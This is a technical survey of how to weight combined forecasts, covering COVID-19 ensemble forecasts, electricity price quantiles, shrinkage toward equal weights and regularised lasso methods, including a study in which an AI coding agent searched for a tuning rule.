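In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) describe how they combined forecasts for the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which supplied the results to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Research teams submitted forecasts of weekly cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead as quantiles. A 90% quantile is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome has a 90% chance of staying below. The hub asked for 7 quantiles for cases and 23 for deaths.

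The usual penalty for a quantile forecast is the quantile loss. At level τ, it is the gap between the outcome and the forecast, multiplied by τ when the outcome is above the forecast and by 1 − τ when it is below. At the 90% level, the loss is therefore nine times as large for an outcome above the forecast as for one equally far below it. The hub measures accuracy with the weighted interval score, which is proportional to the average quantile loss over all the levels, so lower scores are better.

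The hub's trained weights were convex and followed a simple rule:

weight proportional to exp(−θ × relative score)

The relative score compares a forecaster with a naive forecast of no change. At θ = 0 the weights are equal, and a larger θ gives better forecasters more weight. With θ = 5, two forecasters with relative scores of 0.8 and 1.0 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Each week, the researchers chose the θ that would have worked best over a recent training window. The main version used a 12-week window and took a weighted median of the quantiles from the ten forecasters with the best recent scores. Using a median limits the effect of a single extreme forecast. All horizons, quantiles and states shared the same weights.

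Ray and colleagues then estimated separate weights for each horizon. For case forecasts, this slightly improved accuracy one and two weeks ahead and slightly reduced it three and four weeks ahead. They suggest two reasons.

Errors are larger at long horizons, so those horizons dominate the total score that determines the shared weights. A regression example shows how this can help one horizon at the other's expense. Suppose two forecasters have the same number of past outcomes at a short and a long horizon, with independent errors, and everything at the long horizon is twice as large. Minimising the total squared error then makes the shared weight 0.2 times the short horizon's own estimate plus 0.8 times the long horizon's. Its sampling variance is 0.68 times that of a separate estimate. If the best weights for the two horizons differ by δ, the shared weight differs from the short horizon's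 best weight by 0.8δ on average and from the long horizon's by 0.2δ.

Sharing weights therefore improves short-horizon forecasts only when δ is below about 0.7 standard errors of a separate estimate, but it improves long-horizon forecasts up to about 2.8 standard errors. Between those limits, separate weights are better at the short horizon and worse at the long one, as they were for COVID-19 cases.

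The other reason is a shortage of outcomes. Nobody can score a four-week forecast until four weeks have passed, so a four-week training window contains four weeks of scored forecasts at the one-week horizon but only one at the four-week horizon. Sharing weights across horizons raises the four-week horizon's total from one to ten. In a 12-week window, sharing raises it from 9 to 42, a much smaller proportional gain.

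The loss from separate weights at long horizons shrank as the training window grew. Ray and colleagues take this as support for the second reason, but it fits the first equally well, because in the regression example the long-horizon loss from separate weights also shrinks as the estimates become more precise. They mention using separate weights at short horizons and shared weights at long ones as a compromise, but kept the shared weights for simplicity because the gains were so small.

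### Trained weights for cases and deaths

The hub's comparison of trained weights with equal weights was more decisive. Through the end of April 2021, while the researchers were developing their methods, trained weights were more accurate for both cases and deaths. The researchers then fixed the methods and tested them on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. Trained weights were still more accurate for deaths but much less accurate for cases. For cases, the weighted median's average score, measured in weekly cases, was about 2,400 higher (worse) than the score of the equally weighted median of all forecasters.

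Cases and deaths had much the same training window, places and weighting rule, so the length of the record cannot explain the difference. Ray and colleagues attribute it to how steady the forecasters' skill was. Deaths follow cases, so a good model of deaths can use recent cases to anticipate a change in trend. Cases have no comparable early signal, and the models with the best recent record often extended the current trend.

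In July 2021, only one forecaster predicted rapid growth in cases at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. It kept predicting growth as the wave faded, and a few weeks later it had the worst score. The trained combination gave it more weight just as its accuracy collapsed. Much the same happened with another model in the Omicron wave of January 2022. As in the earlier two-forecaster example, the best weight became outdated, but here it did so within weeks.

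In a later analysis, the researchers capped the weight of any single forecaster. A cap of 20% or 30% made the case forecasts much more accurate, with the gains mostly near the peaks of waves. For deaths, a cap of 30% or more made little difference, because the trained weights rarely exceeded it. The researchers chose these caps after seeing the failures, so the improvement is weaker evidence than the results from the test period.

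Ray and colleagues also calculated, in hindsight, the best weights for each week. A forecaster's best weight in one week was only weakly correlated with its best weight in the next. They took this as a sign that the best weights may change often, but sampling noise alone would produce the same pattern. If the best weights never changed and each week's estimate had its own independent error, the correlation would be zero. The collapse in the Delta wave is better evidence of changing skill, because the researchers can identify what went wrong.

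### Eighteen steps ahead

Cerqueira and Torgo (2023), in *Multi-output Ensembles for Multi-step Forecasting*, compared ways of setting weights for longer-horizon forecasts of 3,568 series, including electricity use, traffic, taxi rides and cash withdrawals. They fitted 40 statistical and machine-learning models to each series, dropped the least accurate quarter, and combined the remaining 30 to forecast the next 18 steps. Average series length ranged from 735 to about 7,000 observations across data sets.

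They tested eight combination rules with four ways of setting the weights along the horizon:

- Use each model's average error over all 18 steps.
- Estimate separate weights for each step.
- Estimate weights for the first step and use them for every step.
- Estimate weights for the last step and use them for every step.

The choice among these four made little difference to a rule's average rank. The two best rules did best with the first-step weights and second best with separate weights. One weights each forecaster by its errors on the latest 50 observations, and the other trains an extra model to predict the size of each forecaster's next error.

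One-step errors can be a better guide to 18-step forecasts than 18-step errors are, if the same models are good at both horizons. One-step errors contain fewer unforeseeable shocks, so they give a more precise estimate of relative skill. They also overlap less. Two 18-step forecasts made one step apart share 17 of their 18 steps, so a window of 50 observations covers fewer than three separate 18-step periods. The COVID-19 result has a similar explanation, since long-horizon forecasts there also gained from the more plentiful short-horizon outcomes.

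Equal weights became harder to beat as the horizon grew. Five of the eight rules had a lower median error than equal weights one step ahead, but only two did 18 steps ahead. Even the rule that predicts errors beat equal weights by more than 1% in only about 40% of series and was more than 1% worse in about 25%. Cerqueira and Torgo compared the four weighting schemes mainly by average rank over the whole horizon. Ranks don't show how large the differences are, and averaging over the horizon could make a scheme that helped at short horizons and hurt at long ones look neutral.

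### Separate weights for each quantile

Forecasting the distribution of a single outcome involves many tasks, one per quantile, and forecasters may well be better at some than at others. For example, a forecaster may judge the middle of the distribution well but set the tails too narrow.

The cost of estimating separate weights depends on the quantile. For p forecasters, T independent periods and weights that sum to one, a large-sample calculation like the one for squared error gives

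estimation cost ≈ (p − 1) τ(1 − τ) / (2T × f)

where f is the probability density of the combined error at that quantile. For normally distributed errors, the smallest attainable quantile loss has a simple form too, so one can express the cost as a share of it. The share is about 0.8(p − 1)/T for the median, 3.6(p − 1)/T for the 2.5% quantile and 7(p − 1)/T for the 1% quantile. In proportion to the loss, weights for the 1% quantile are about nine times as costly to estimate as weights for the median, because so few outcomes fall in the tail.

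The COVID-19 hub also tried separate weights for each quantile, which made the average score worse. The combined distributions became narrower, and their intervals contained the outcomes less often than they should have, especially for cases. Tail outcomes were scarce. Over 12 weeks and 57 states and territories, a perfectly calibrated 97.5% quantile would have had about 17 outcomes above it at the one-week horizon, and many of those would have come from the same wave.

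Scarce outcomes can also explain why the distributions narrowed. If no outcome in a window exceeds anyone's 97.5% quantile, the forecaster with the lowest 97.5% quantile has the smallest loss at that level. With separate weights, that forecaster gets more weight in the upper tail, whether or not its confidence is justified. Shared weights reduce this problem because a forecaster also has to do well in the middle of the distribution.

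Quantiles differ from horizons in how much new information each one adds. If the gaps between the forecasters are perfectly correlated across quantile levels and the combination is correctly specified, the estimated weights for the 50% and 51% quantiles have a correlation of about 0.98, because almost every outcome falls on the same side of both. The correlation for the 50% and 2.5% quantiles is only about 0.16. Neighbouring quantiles are the most likely to have the same best weights, but sharing weights between them removes hardly any noise from the estimates.

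### Electricity prices by hour and quantile

Berrisch and Ziel (2023), in *Multivariate Probabilistic CRPS Learning with an Application to Day-Ahead Electricity Prices*, found a case where finer weights were slightly better than equal ones. They combined eight neural-network forecasts of German electricity prices for the 24 hours of the next day, with 99 quantiles for each hour. Using one weight per forecaster leaves seven free weights, while using a separate set for each hour and quantile leaves 16,632.

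Their method starts from equal weights and, after each outcome, shifts a little weight towards forecasters that would have reduced the loss, rather than refitting all the weights each day. The weights are always convex. Smoothing pulls the weights for neighbouring hours and quantiles towards each other, a form of soft sharing. Forgetting gives old performance less influence than recent performance.

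The data cover 736 days from the end of 2018 to the end of 2020. The first 182 days were used to tune the method and the other 554 to test it. The score in the table is the continuous ranked probability score, approximated by the average quantile loss.

| Weights | Score | Improvement on equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.295 | |
| One per forecaster | 1.2933 | 0.13% |
| Separate for each hour | 1.2936 | 0.11% |
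| Separate for each quantile | 1.2918 | 0.25% |
| Separate for each hour and quantile | 1.2936 | 0.11% |
| The same, with smoothing | 1.2918 | 0.25% |
| The same, with forgetting but no smoothing | 1.2855 | 0.73% |
| The same, with both | 1.2845 | 0.81% |

Combining forecasts with more than 16,000 unsmoothed weights was about as accurate as using seven. Smoothing the weights helped slightly, but most of the total improvement came from forgetting. Of the versions in the table, only the two with forgetting were significantly more accurate than equal weights. Their gain depended on adjusting the forgetting rate during the test. With a rate chosen once from the early data, forgetting alone scored 1.2930.

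Berrisch and Ziel conclude that the market changed. Several forecasters' weights shifted around June 2019 and again around March 2020, when Germany introduced strict pandemic measures. They did not report a version with forgetting and only one weight per forecaster, so it is unclear how much of the 0.81% requires separate weights. The best version kept some variation in weights between hours and quantiles, although it could have smoothed nearly all of it away. This is modest evidence that the variation was useful.

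The researchers repeated the test with two groups of four forecasters, one that assumed normal distributions and one that used a more flexible shape. In both groups, separate unsmoothed weights for each hour and quantile scored about 0.2% better than one weight per forecaster. With all eight forecasters, this advantage disappeared. This pattern is expected because estimation error rises with the number of forecasters, but the differences are too small to be strong evidence.

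Separate weights for each quantile can also put the combined quantiles out of order. The combined 40% quantile can end up above the 41% one, for example, which is impossible for a real distribution. With unsmoothed weights, this kind of crossing happened for at least one hour on every one of the 554 test days, and with smoothing alone it happened on 5 of them. Putting the quantiles back in order is an easy fix, and *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (Fakoor, Kim and colleagues, 2021) proves that it can never increase the total quantile loss.

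### Finer weights on randomly split data

Fakoor and colleagues report the clearest success for fine weights. They combined six models on 34 standard prediction data sets, with 99 quantiles per outcome. "Coarse" weighting gives each model one weight (scalar weighting, 5 free weights). "Medium" weighting gives each model one weight per quantile (vector weighting, 495 free weights). "Fine" weighting also lets each combined quantile use any of a model's quantiles (matrix weighting, 58,707 free weights). All the weights were convex. In another version, a neural network varied the weights with the features of each case.

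More flexible weights generally did better, and the most flexible version did best overall. One reason is that coarse weights restrict the shape of the combined distribution. If two forecasters both report normal distributions centred on zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, then averaging their quantiles with coarse weights always gives another normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1.5 if the weights are equal. If the outcome is skewed, medium weights can follow the narrow forecaster below the median and the wide one above it. Coarse weights can therefore reduce accuracy substantially even when the two forecasters are equally good on average.

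The advantage was largest on data sets where the outcome was most predictable. That fits the earlier result that unforeseeable shocks increase the error from estimating weights but don't change the error from restricting them to be equal. However, Fakoor and colleagues measured predictability by how well their own most flexible method did on the test data, so a data set on which that method happened to do well also counted as more predictable. This may exaggerate the pattern.

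Constraints were still useful. Quantile regression averaging fits a linear regression to the models' quantiles without requiring convex weights. Its average score was slightly worse, but on some data sets it scored up to 50% worse than the most flexible convex version, and it did not beat that version on any data set.

The researchers divided each data set at random into 72% for training, 18% for tuning and 10% for testing, so they did not test the models on a future period. With a random split, a model's relative skill differs between training and testing only by chance, and no change like the Delta wave can occur between the two. The results show that fine weights can be worth estimating under stable conditions, but they are not evidence that conditions are stable in forecasting.

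### Weights shared between places

The US hub kept each forecaster's weight the same across states. Ray and colleagues explored variations, including separate weights for groups of places, but none led to substantial gains.

When Ray and colleagues applied the trained method to a similar European hub, it was less accurate than the equally weighted median for both cases and deaths. This may be because it had too few forecasters to average, rather than because its weights were wrong. The method chose the ten best forecasters for the continent as a whole, but about half of the European teams covered only a few countries. In many countries, only a few of the ten had submitted a forecast, and the method divided all the weight among them, while the equally weighted median could use every forecaster available. Ray and colleagues suggest including all forecasters, or estimating weights within groups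 of countries that the same teams cover, but they did not test either in Europe.

Seasonal climate forecasts have the opposite problem, with many places and few periods, since each year adds only one winter at each point on the map. Suppose there are six climate models and 30 past winters. By the earlier formula, estimating signed weights separately at one grid point adds 21% to the minimum error variance. Pooling that point with its eight neighbours raises the number of observations to 270 but adds little information, because neighbouring points have nearly the same weather. If their estimated weights have a correlation of 0.8, nine points provide only as much information as about 1.2 independent ones, and estimation still adds about 16%. Points further away would add more information but are less likely to have the same best weights.

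Ridge regression can reduce the remaining noise by penalising the squared distance between the weights and a target, such as equal weights. For example, suppose the best weight on the first of two models is 0.7, the gap between their forecasts has a variance of 0.5, and the smallest attainable error variance is 1. With 30 winters of data, the best penalty keeps about 38% of the estimated weight's distance from one half. If unpredictable weather raises the error variance to 4, it keeps only 13%. The weights therefore move closer to equality where the models have little skill, even if one model is better than the other.

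### Weights that change with the context

Weights can also be refined by letting them depend on circumstances such as the day of the week. Fazla, Aydin and colleagues (2022), in *Context-Aware Ensemble Learning for Time Series*, did this with two forecasters and compared unrestricted, signed and convex weights. A machine-learning model produced a new pair of weights each day, using information about the context but not the forecasts themselves.

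The first experiment used artificial data in which the outcome was an exact mixture of the two forecasts. The true weights were always positive, summed to one, and changed in a regular cycle of 2, 4 or 16 steps. The table gives the total squared error over 100 test observations.

| Length of cycle | Unrestricted | Signed | Convex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.102 | 0.067 | 0.006 |
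| 16 | 6.65 | 2.72 | 0.21 |

Fazla and colleagues explain the ranking by the larger range of weights that the less restricted versions must search. This difficulty is different from sampling error. The data contain no noise, so two suitable observations from each point in the cycle would determine the unrestricted weights exactly, and the training data contained 630 observations. The errors arose because the neural network did not find the exact solution. The restrictions were also true by design, so they could not do any harm.

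The researchers then used two real data series. One was 1,000 days of residential gas demand in Turkey, with the last 300 days used for testing. The other was 1,941 days of sales in one department of a Walmart store, with the last 100 used for testing. The two forecasters were a linear seasonal model and a model built from decision trees. The tree model did better on both series, and the table gives total squared error relative to the tree model's.

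| Method for choosing the weights | Gas demand | Store sales |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, signed | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Decision trees, convex | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Neural network, unrestricted | 1.23 | did not converge |
| Neural network, signed | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Neural network, convex | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Fixed weights from a linear regression | 1.25 | 1.17 |

Decision trees with unrestricted weights did not converge on either series. One likely reason is that, without the sum-to-one rule, the trees must learn from the data that the two weights should add up to roughly one in every context. Forbidding negative weights had no consistent effect. For gas demand, it helped when decision trees set the weights and hurt when a neural network did.

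Estimation error is unlikely to explain the poor result for fixed weights. Even with only 200 days of data, estimating two weights should add about 1% to the squared error, not 17% or 25%. It is more likely that conditions changed between training and testing, or that the forecasts in the training data were unrealistically accurate because the models had already seen the outcomes. The table also doesn't show that context improves the weights, because the fixed weights came from a regression without the constraints, and Fazla and colleagues don't report results for equal weights or for fixed weights that sum to one.

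### Record length or changing skill

The number of weights does not predict these results. Using thousands of weights did not hurt accuracy for electricity prices, but a rule with a single fitted number performed poorly for COVID-19 cases. Two other differences between the studies are more informative.

The length of the record may explain the results where finer weights divided up scarce outcomes, as with COVID-19 forecasts four weeks ahead or far into the tails. It matters less when the method limits how far the weights can move. The electricity weights started out equal and changed gradually, so they avoided the estimation error that comes with fitting thousands of weights freely.

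Changes in relative skill are the better explanation for cases and deaths, because the records were equally long. They also fit the contrast between the randomly split data sets and the electricity market. Skill was stable in the randomly split data sets, and the finest weights performed best. In the electricity market, discounting old performance improved accuracy more than weighting the hours and quantiles separately. Sharing weights across tasks does not solve the problem of changing skill. If a forecaster's skill collapses on every task at once, sharing gives a more precise estimate of its past skill, but the resulting weights are wrong for every task.

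None of the studies measured how far the best weights differ from one task to another, although the accuracy lost by restricting the weights depends on that difference. Few compared coarse and fine weights with the right amount of shrinkage for each, so a poor result for fine weights may reflect noise that a penalty could have removed. The studies also covered few separate episodes. The hub's test period contained thousands of forecasts but only two large waves of cases, and a single forecaster's behaviour in each had a large effect on the result. Better scores also need not lead to better decisions. Berrisch and Ziel cite a study by Nitka and Weron in which a similar method clearly improved the scores of electricity price forecasts, but trading profits did not rise as much.

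Lengthening the training record while keeping the forecasters and the test period fixed could separate estimation error from the error caused by restricting the weights. Estimation error would shrink, and any remaining disadvantage of the coarser weights would come from the restriction. Ray and colleagues came closest to this test when they compared training windows of 4, 8 and 12 weeks and the full history. They found at most a slight advantage for 8 to 12 weeks. But longer windows also included data from earlier phases of the epidemic, when different forecasters were doing well, so the gain from more data and the loss from older data may have cancelled out.

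## Choosing from data how tightly to constrain

Most of the comparisons so far are between freely estimated weights and fully constrained ones. Shrinkage is an intermediate option that pulls estimated weights part of the way towards a target. Equal weights are the extreme case, where the estimates are pulled all the way.

### The best share of equal weights

Take two forecasters again. Let ŵ be the estimated signed weight on the first, w* the best weight, and b the distance of w* from one half. Suppose that ŵ equals w* on average over samples, and let V now be the variance of ŵ. Mixing in a share α of equal weights gives

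w = α × ½ + (1 − α)ŵ

This weight misses w* by −αb + (1 − α)(ŵ − w*). The second part averages zero, so the expected squared miss is

α²b² + (1 − α)²V

Multiplying by D, the variance of the gap between the forecasts, turns this into extra error variance. At α = 1 only the restriction cost remains, and at α = 0 only the estimation cost. Setting the slope to zero gives

best α = V / (V + b²)

The expected squared miss is then Vb²/(V + b²), which is smaller than both V and b².

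In the running example, with standard deviations of 1 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.5, signed and equal weights perform equally well at about 22 observations. V then equals b², so the best share to place on equal weights is one half, which reduces the extra variance from 0.039 to 0.020. With 80 observations, the best share is 22%, and the extra variance is 0.0085, compared with 0.0109 for signed weights and 0.039 for equal weights.

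A penalty of λ(w − ½)² on the weight has the same effect. An infinite λ makes the weights equal. The best λ is s²/(Tb²), where s² is the smallest attainable error variance and T is the number of observations, so the best penalty gets weaker as T grows.

In practice, b is unknown. The obvious estimate, ŵ − ½, is very noisy, and its square averages b² + V, so it overstates the distance and leads to too little shrinkage. The table shows the effect when ŵ is normally distributed and V is known. Each entry is the expected loss relative to the expected loss from signed weights, and the last column always uses a share of one half.

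| Distance b, in standard errors of ŵ | Equal weights | Best share, b known | Share from estimated b | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 1.18 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 9.00 | 0.90 | 1.24 | 2.50 |

The mixture always beats both extremes when b is known, but when b is estimated, it does so in the running example only between about 16 and 47 observations. The half-and-half mixture, which doesn't require an estimate of b, beats both extremes between about 8 and 66 observations.

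Estimating the share works better with many forecasters, because their weights together give more evidence about the typical distance from equality. The best share is the loss from estimation divided by the sum of the losses from estimation and from the restriction. At the break-even point with 33 free weights, the standard James-Stein shrinkage rule reduces the loss to about 54% of either extreme's. Perfect knowledge would reduce it to 50%, and the single-weight rule in the table reduces it only to 78%.

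### Setting the tightness with a prior

Diebold and Pauly proposed in 1990 to treat equal weights as a prior belief about the regression weights. With two forecasters, the prior for the weight can be a normal distribution centred on one half with standard deviation τ. The data then update the expected weight to a mixture of one half and ŵ, with a share V/(V + τ²) on one half. This is the formula above with τ² in place of b², so τ is in effect a guess at how far the best weight usually lies from one half. A τ of zero gives equal weights, and a very large τ gives the ordinary regression.

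The guess can be quite rough. In the running example, b is 0.18, and with 22 observations any τ between 0.1 and 0.4 keeps the extra variance below 0.029, compared with 0.039 for either extreme.

Zou and colleagues use the same idea to choose between kinds of constraint. In their Bayesian procedure, the allowed weights are those where the prior density is positive. The most probable weights given the data are the allowed weights that minimise the squared error minus the logarithm of the prior density. If the prior is uniform over convex weights, this is regression with convex weights. A Dirichlet prior, a standard distribution for positive numbers that sum to one, can also favour equal weights within that region. With two forecasters and both parameters set to 10, each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.11 around one half.

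This makes the assumption behind a constraint explicit but doesn't show which assumption is right. Zou and colleagues also recommend non-negative weights because such weights resemble the probabilities that each model is true. That argument is weak when none of the models is true. For example, if two forecasters each see a different part of the outcome, the best weights can both be one.

A prior can also take the form of simulated data. In *The Simulacrum*, Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026) model a series as a convex combination of an ARIMA process and an exponential smoothing process, both driven by common shocks. They draw many sets of parameters, simulate several series from each set, and train a neural network to minimise its error on the simulated series. The trained network then forecasts a real series directly from its history, without fitting the two models or estimating weights.

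The network in effect learns from the simulated series how far the best weights tend to be from equal and how much a short history reveals about them. On real data, the method is competitive with equal weights and sometimes better. It improves on the best reported results for several data sets in the Monash archive, a public forecasting collection. But it needs forecasters whose behaviour can be simulated, so it is hard to apply to a panel of economists. If the best weights never change within a simulated series, the network will rely too heavily on old data in real series where they do change.

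### Calculating the share from past errors

Blanc and Setzer (2020), in *Bias–Variance Trade-Off and Shrinkage of Weights in Forecast Combination*, calculate how far to move from signed weights toward equal weights instead of relying on a prior guess. They derive the expected squared error of every mixture of the two, split it into the parts due to estimation and to restriction, and choose the mixture that minimises the total.

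For example, with four forecasters and 40 observations, estimating signed weights adds about 8.3% to the minimum variance. If equal weights add 5%, the best mixture puts 62% of the weight on equal weights and adds only 3.1%. With 34 forecasters and 85 quarters, estimation adds 65%. If equal weights add 10%, the best mixture puts 87% on them and adds 8.7%. In a large panel with a short history, even a perfectly tuned mixture can gain very little over the average.

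In practice, the accuracy lost by constraining the weights has to be estimated from the same covariance matrix that produced the unreliable weights. A rule that doesn't account for how closely signed weights fit past data will shrink the weights too little.

Feng and colleagues avoid the problem by using two periods. They estimate signed weights on a training period, then choose the share of equal weights that would have given the lowest squared error on a later validation period. The calculation uses an identity for weights that sum to one:

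combined mean squared error = weighted average of the individual ones − Σ wᵢwⱼ × (mean squared gap between forecasts i and j)

where the sum runs over all pairs. Along the line from the signed weights to equal weights, this is a parabola in the share, so the best share has an exact formula. Feng and colleagues set it to zero or one if it falls outside that range.

With two forecasters, the validation period determines the final weight, and the training period only limits how far the weight can go. Suppose the training weight is 0.9 and the best weight on the validation period is 0.7. The procedure then picks a share of one half, which gives 0.7. The final weight is therefore based on less data than an ordinary regression would use. The procedure makes more sense with many forecasters, where the validation period has to determine only one number.

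The share also helps show when equal weighting works. It should be near one when the rows of the error covariance matrix have nearly equal sums. Feng and colleagues also compare the matrix's largest eigenvalue with the sum of all its entries divided by the number of forecasters. When the errors move strongly together, these two numbers match if the row sums are equal. A large common shock can make both this check and the row sums misleading. In the running example, the two numbers are 1.86 and 1.82. Adding a shared shock with a variance of 9 brings them within about 0.01% of each other, yet the best weights are still 0.68 and 0.32. The estimated share doesn't have this weakness, because it depends on how the mixtures would have performed.

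Feng and colleagues applied the method to forecasts of US stock returns in excess of the Treasury bill rate, using 13 predictors and data for 1996 to 2019. One month ahead, the method's forecasts had a lower squared error than the historical average return in every sample split, by up to 5.4%. Signed weights and equal weights each did worse than the historical average. The share of equal weights was usually close to one at this horizon, which suggests that the gains came from the cases where it was lower.

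No method dominated at three and six months. At one and two years, the best method used signed weights with a bias correction and more emphasis on recent errors, an approach Feng and colleagues take from Blanc and Setzer. But the data contain only twelve separate two-year periods, and the method's gains shrank when the researchers extended the data to 2024.

### Testing constraints on held-out data

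The other procedure of Zou and colleagues chooses among unrestricted, signed, non-negative, convex and fixed-norm weights by the length of a prediction interval. It has four steps:

- Split the observations at random into three equal parts.
- Fit the individual models on the first part.
- For each constraint, estimate the weights on the second part.
- On the third part, find the margin of error that would have covered, say, 90% of the outcomes, and keep the constraint with the smallest margin.

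The procedure requires no assumption about the distribution of the errors, but splitting a short record into three parts leaves few observations in each. With 60 quarters, each part has 20, and the 90% margin is the second-largest error in the third part. A single bad quarter can therefore determine which constraint is chosen. The random split also hides any change in relative skill, as it does in Fakoor and colleagues' data sets. For forecasting, the latest observations would make a better third part. Zou and colleagues' simulations compare the constraints but don't test this way of choosing among them.

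The partially egalitarian lasso in *Machine Learning for Regularized Survey Forecast Combination* (Diebold and Shin, 2019) drops some forecasters and shrinks the weights of the rest towards equality. The usual version has two steps. An ordinary lasso first sets some weights to zero, and a second regression on the remaining forecasters then penalises the absolute difference between each weight and an equal share. Each step has its own penalty strength to tune. *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* (2025) applies this two-step version to forecasts of stock-market volatility.

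When Diebold and Shin chose both numbers with hindsight on the European Central Bank's survey, the best solution discarded most of the forecasters and averaged the rest. They therefore proposed skipping the lasso and searching directly for the group whose average had the best record. Averaging the selected forecasters is the limit of the second step as its penalty grows, as *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments* (Diebold, Shin and Zhang, 2020) points out for distribution forecasts. With 23 forecasters there are 145,498 groups of up to six, few enough for a computer to try them all every quarter.

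Someone still has to choose the maximum group size for these averages, which Diebold and Shin present as free of tuning. They also arrived at the method after studying the best solution in hindsight on the same survey, so its good results there are not a clean test.

In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026) asked an AI coding agent to find a rule for tuning the lasso in real time, because the original study left none. The agent repeatedly edited a script, scored it on forecasts of euro-area GDP growth for 2000 to 2016, and kept the changes that lowered the error. Three separate runs tried 661 scripts in all. Shin then scored the best script from each run once on 2017 to 2025. The table gives root mean squared errors relative to the simple average.

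| Method | 2000–2016 | 2017–2025 | 2017–2025 without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partially egalitarian lasso, tuned with hindsight | 0.93 | 0.995 | 0.96 |
| Best average of up to six forecasters | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| The same, also choosing how far back to look | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Agent's rule, run 1 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Agent's rule, run 2 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Agent's rule, run 3 | 0.81 | 1.09 | 1.17 |

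The first row shows the gain from a lasso retuned with hindsight in each period, which is the most this method could have gained. That maximum fell from 7% to 0.5%, or to 4% without the pandemic year, so better tuning could not have prevented the drop.

Choosing the length of the record as well as the group improved accuracy in the first period and reduced it in the second, apart from 2020. The same danger of overfitting is greater for the agent's rules, because each script it tried was another chance to fit noise in the 65 quarters. Run 3, which stayed closest to the original task of tuning the lasso, was less accurate than the simple average. The two successful runs moved towards other methods, such as ranking forecasters and correcting their bias. None of the differences from the simple average in the later period is statistically significant, and Shin warns that the agent's language model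 may have known something about the years after 2016.

### Current forecasts as extra evidence

All of these methods judge forecasters by their past errors. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, also use how far each current forecast lies from the others. In the simplest version, they choose convex weights to minimise

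Σ wᵢ²(fᵢ − f̄)² + λ Σ (wᵢ − sᵢ)²

where f̄ is the average of the current forecasts and sᵢ is a weight based on forecaster i's record. The first term takes weight away from outlying forecasts, and the second pulls the weights towards sᵢ. Su and colleagues average the results of six versions, which differ in how they transform the first term and how they measure the distance in the second.

Suppose three forecasters predict inflation of 1.8%, 2.0% and 2.5%. At λ = 0, the outlier at 2.5% gets a weight of 0.05 and the forecast of 2.0% gets 0.85. Now suppose the outlier has the best record, with an sᵢ of 0.6 against 0.2 for each of the others. At λ = 0.1, its weight rises to 0.33.

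Su and colleagues set sᵢ using a rule from *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* (Soule, Grushka-Cockayne and Merrick, 2024). The rule estimates a separate error variance for each forecaster but gives every pair the same correlation. With 34 forecasters, that leaves 35 numbers to estimate instead of 595. This is also a form of shrinkage, applied to the correlations before the weights are calculated. Soule and colleagues found that the rule outperformed other combination methods on economic and experimental forecasts with little historical data.

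To choose λ, Su and colleagues step through the data in time order. At each step they calculate sᵢ from a fixed window of recent errors, combine the next period's forecasts using each candidate λ, and record the errors. They select the λ with the lowest average error.

They tested the method on sales forecasts for 154 Walmart series from the M5 competition, combining the forecasts of the top 5 to 50 teams. They used the first 21 days for estimation and the last 7 for testing. The method's error was 2% to 6% lower than that of the simple average. With the common-correlation weights alone, the error ranged from 1% higher than the simple average's to 4% lower.

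A regression that shrinks the weights towards zero instead of towards equal weights did far worse. With 20 teams, when there were almost as many weights as days, its error was about six and a half times that of the simple average. With 50 teams, its error was about twice that of the simple average.

This test is narrower than its 154 series suggest, because they all cover the same week and many are totals of the same products. The researchers also picked the teams from the competition's final ranking, which already reflected performance on the test days.

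On the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 2000 to 2025, the method's error was 4% below the simple average's for GDP growth, 6% for the change in unemployment and 3% for inflation, averaged over forecasts for the current and next quarter. Su and colleagues also tried regression with Diebold and Pauly's shrinkage and Blanc and Setzer's rule. Both did worse than the common-correlation weights, which had larger errors than the simple average for all three variables.

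Using current forecasts assumes that a forecast far from the others is more likely to be wrong. This assumption fails when most forecasters make the same mistake. In July 2021, only one forecaster predicted rapid growth in US COVID-19 cases, and it was right. A rule that uses current forecasts would have reduced its weight unless it had a strong record.

### When relative skill changes

Cross-validation tests each constraint setting on periods left out of the estimation, so it shows what would have worked in the past. It is a guide to the future only if the forecasts' relative skill persists.

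To see how much persistence a tuned mixture needs, suppose the best weight was ½ + b while the data accumulated and is now ½ + rb. At r = 1 nothing has changed, at r = 0 the forecasters have become interchangeable, and at r = −1 they have swapped places. If the mixture keeps a fraction k of the estimated weight's distance from one half, its expected squared miss is

(k − r)²b² + k²V

If only a fraction r of the old advantage survives, the best k is r times what it would be under stable conditions. However long the record, a mixture that uses the best share for stable conditions is as accurate as equal weights when r is one half and less accurate when r is smaller.

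The table shows the extra error variance in the running example after 80 observations, assuming D has not changed. The tuned mixture keeps 78% of the estimated distance.

| Best weight now | Equal weights | Half and half | Tuned mixture | Signed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 (no change) | 0.039 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| 0.59 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.021 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.012 | 0.031 | 0.050 |
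| 0.32 (swapped) | 0.039 | 0.091 | 0.131 | 0.167 |

Equal weights gain from instability when forecasters' advantages tend to fade or reverse. Rich and Tracy's finding that some forecasters do better in calm periods and others in volatile ones suggests that reversals happen. But if the best weight is as likely to move away from one half as towards it, by the same amount, the change adds the same expected loss to every column and so does not favour equal weights.

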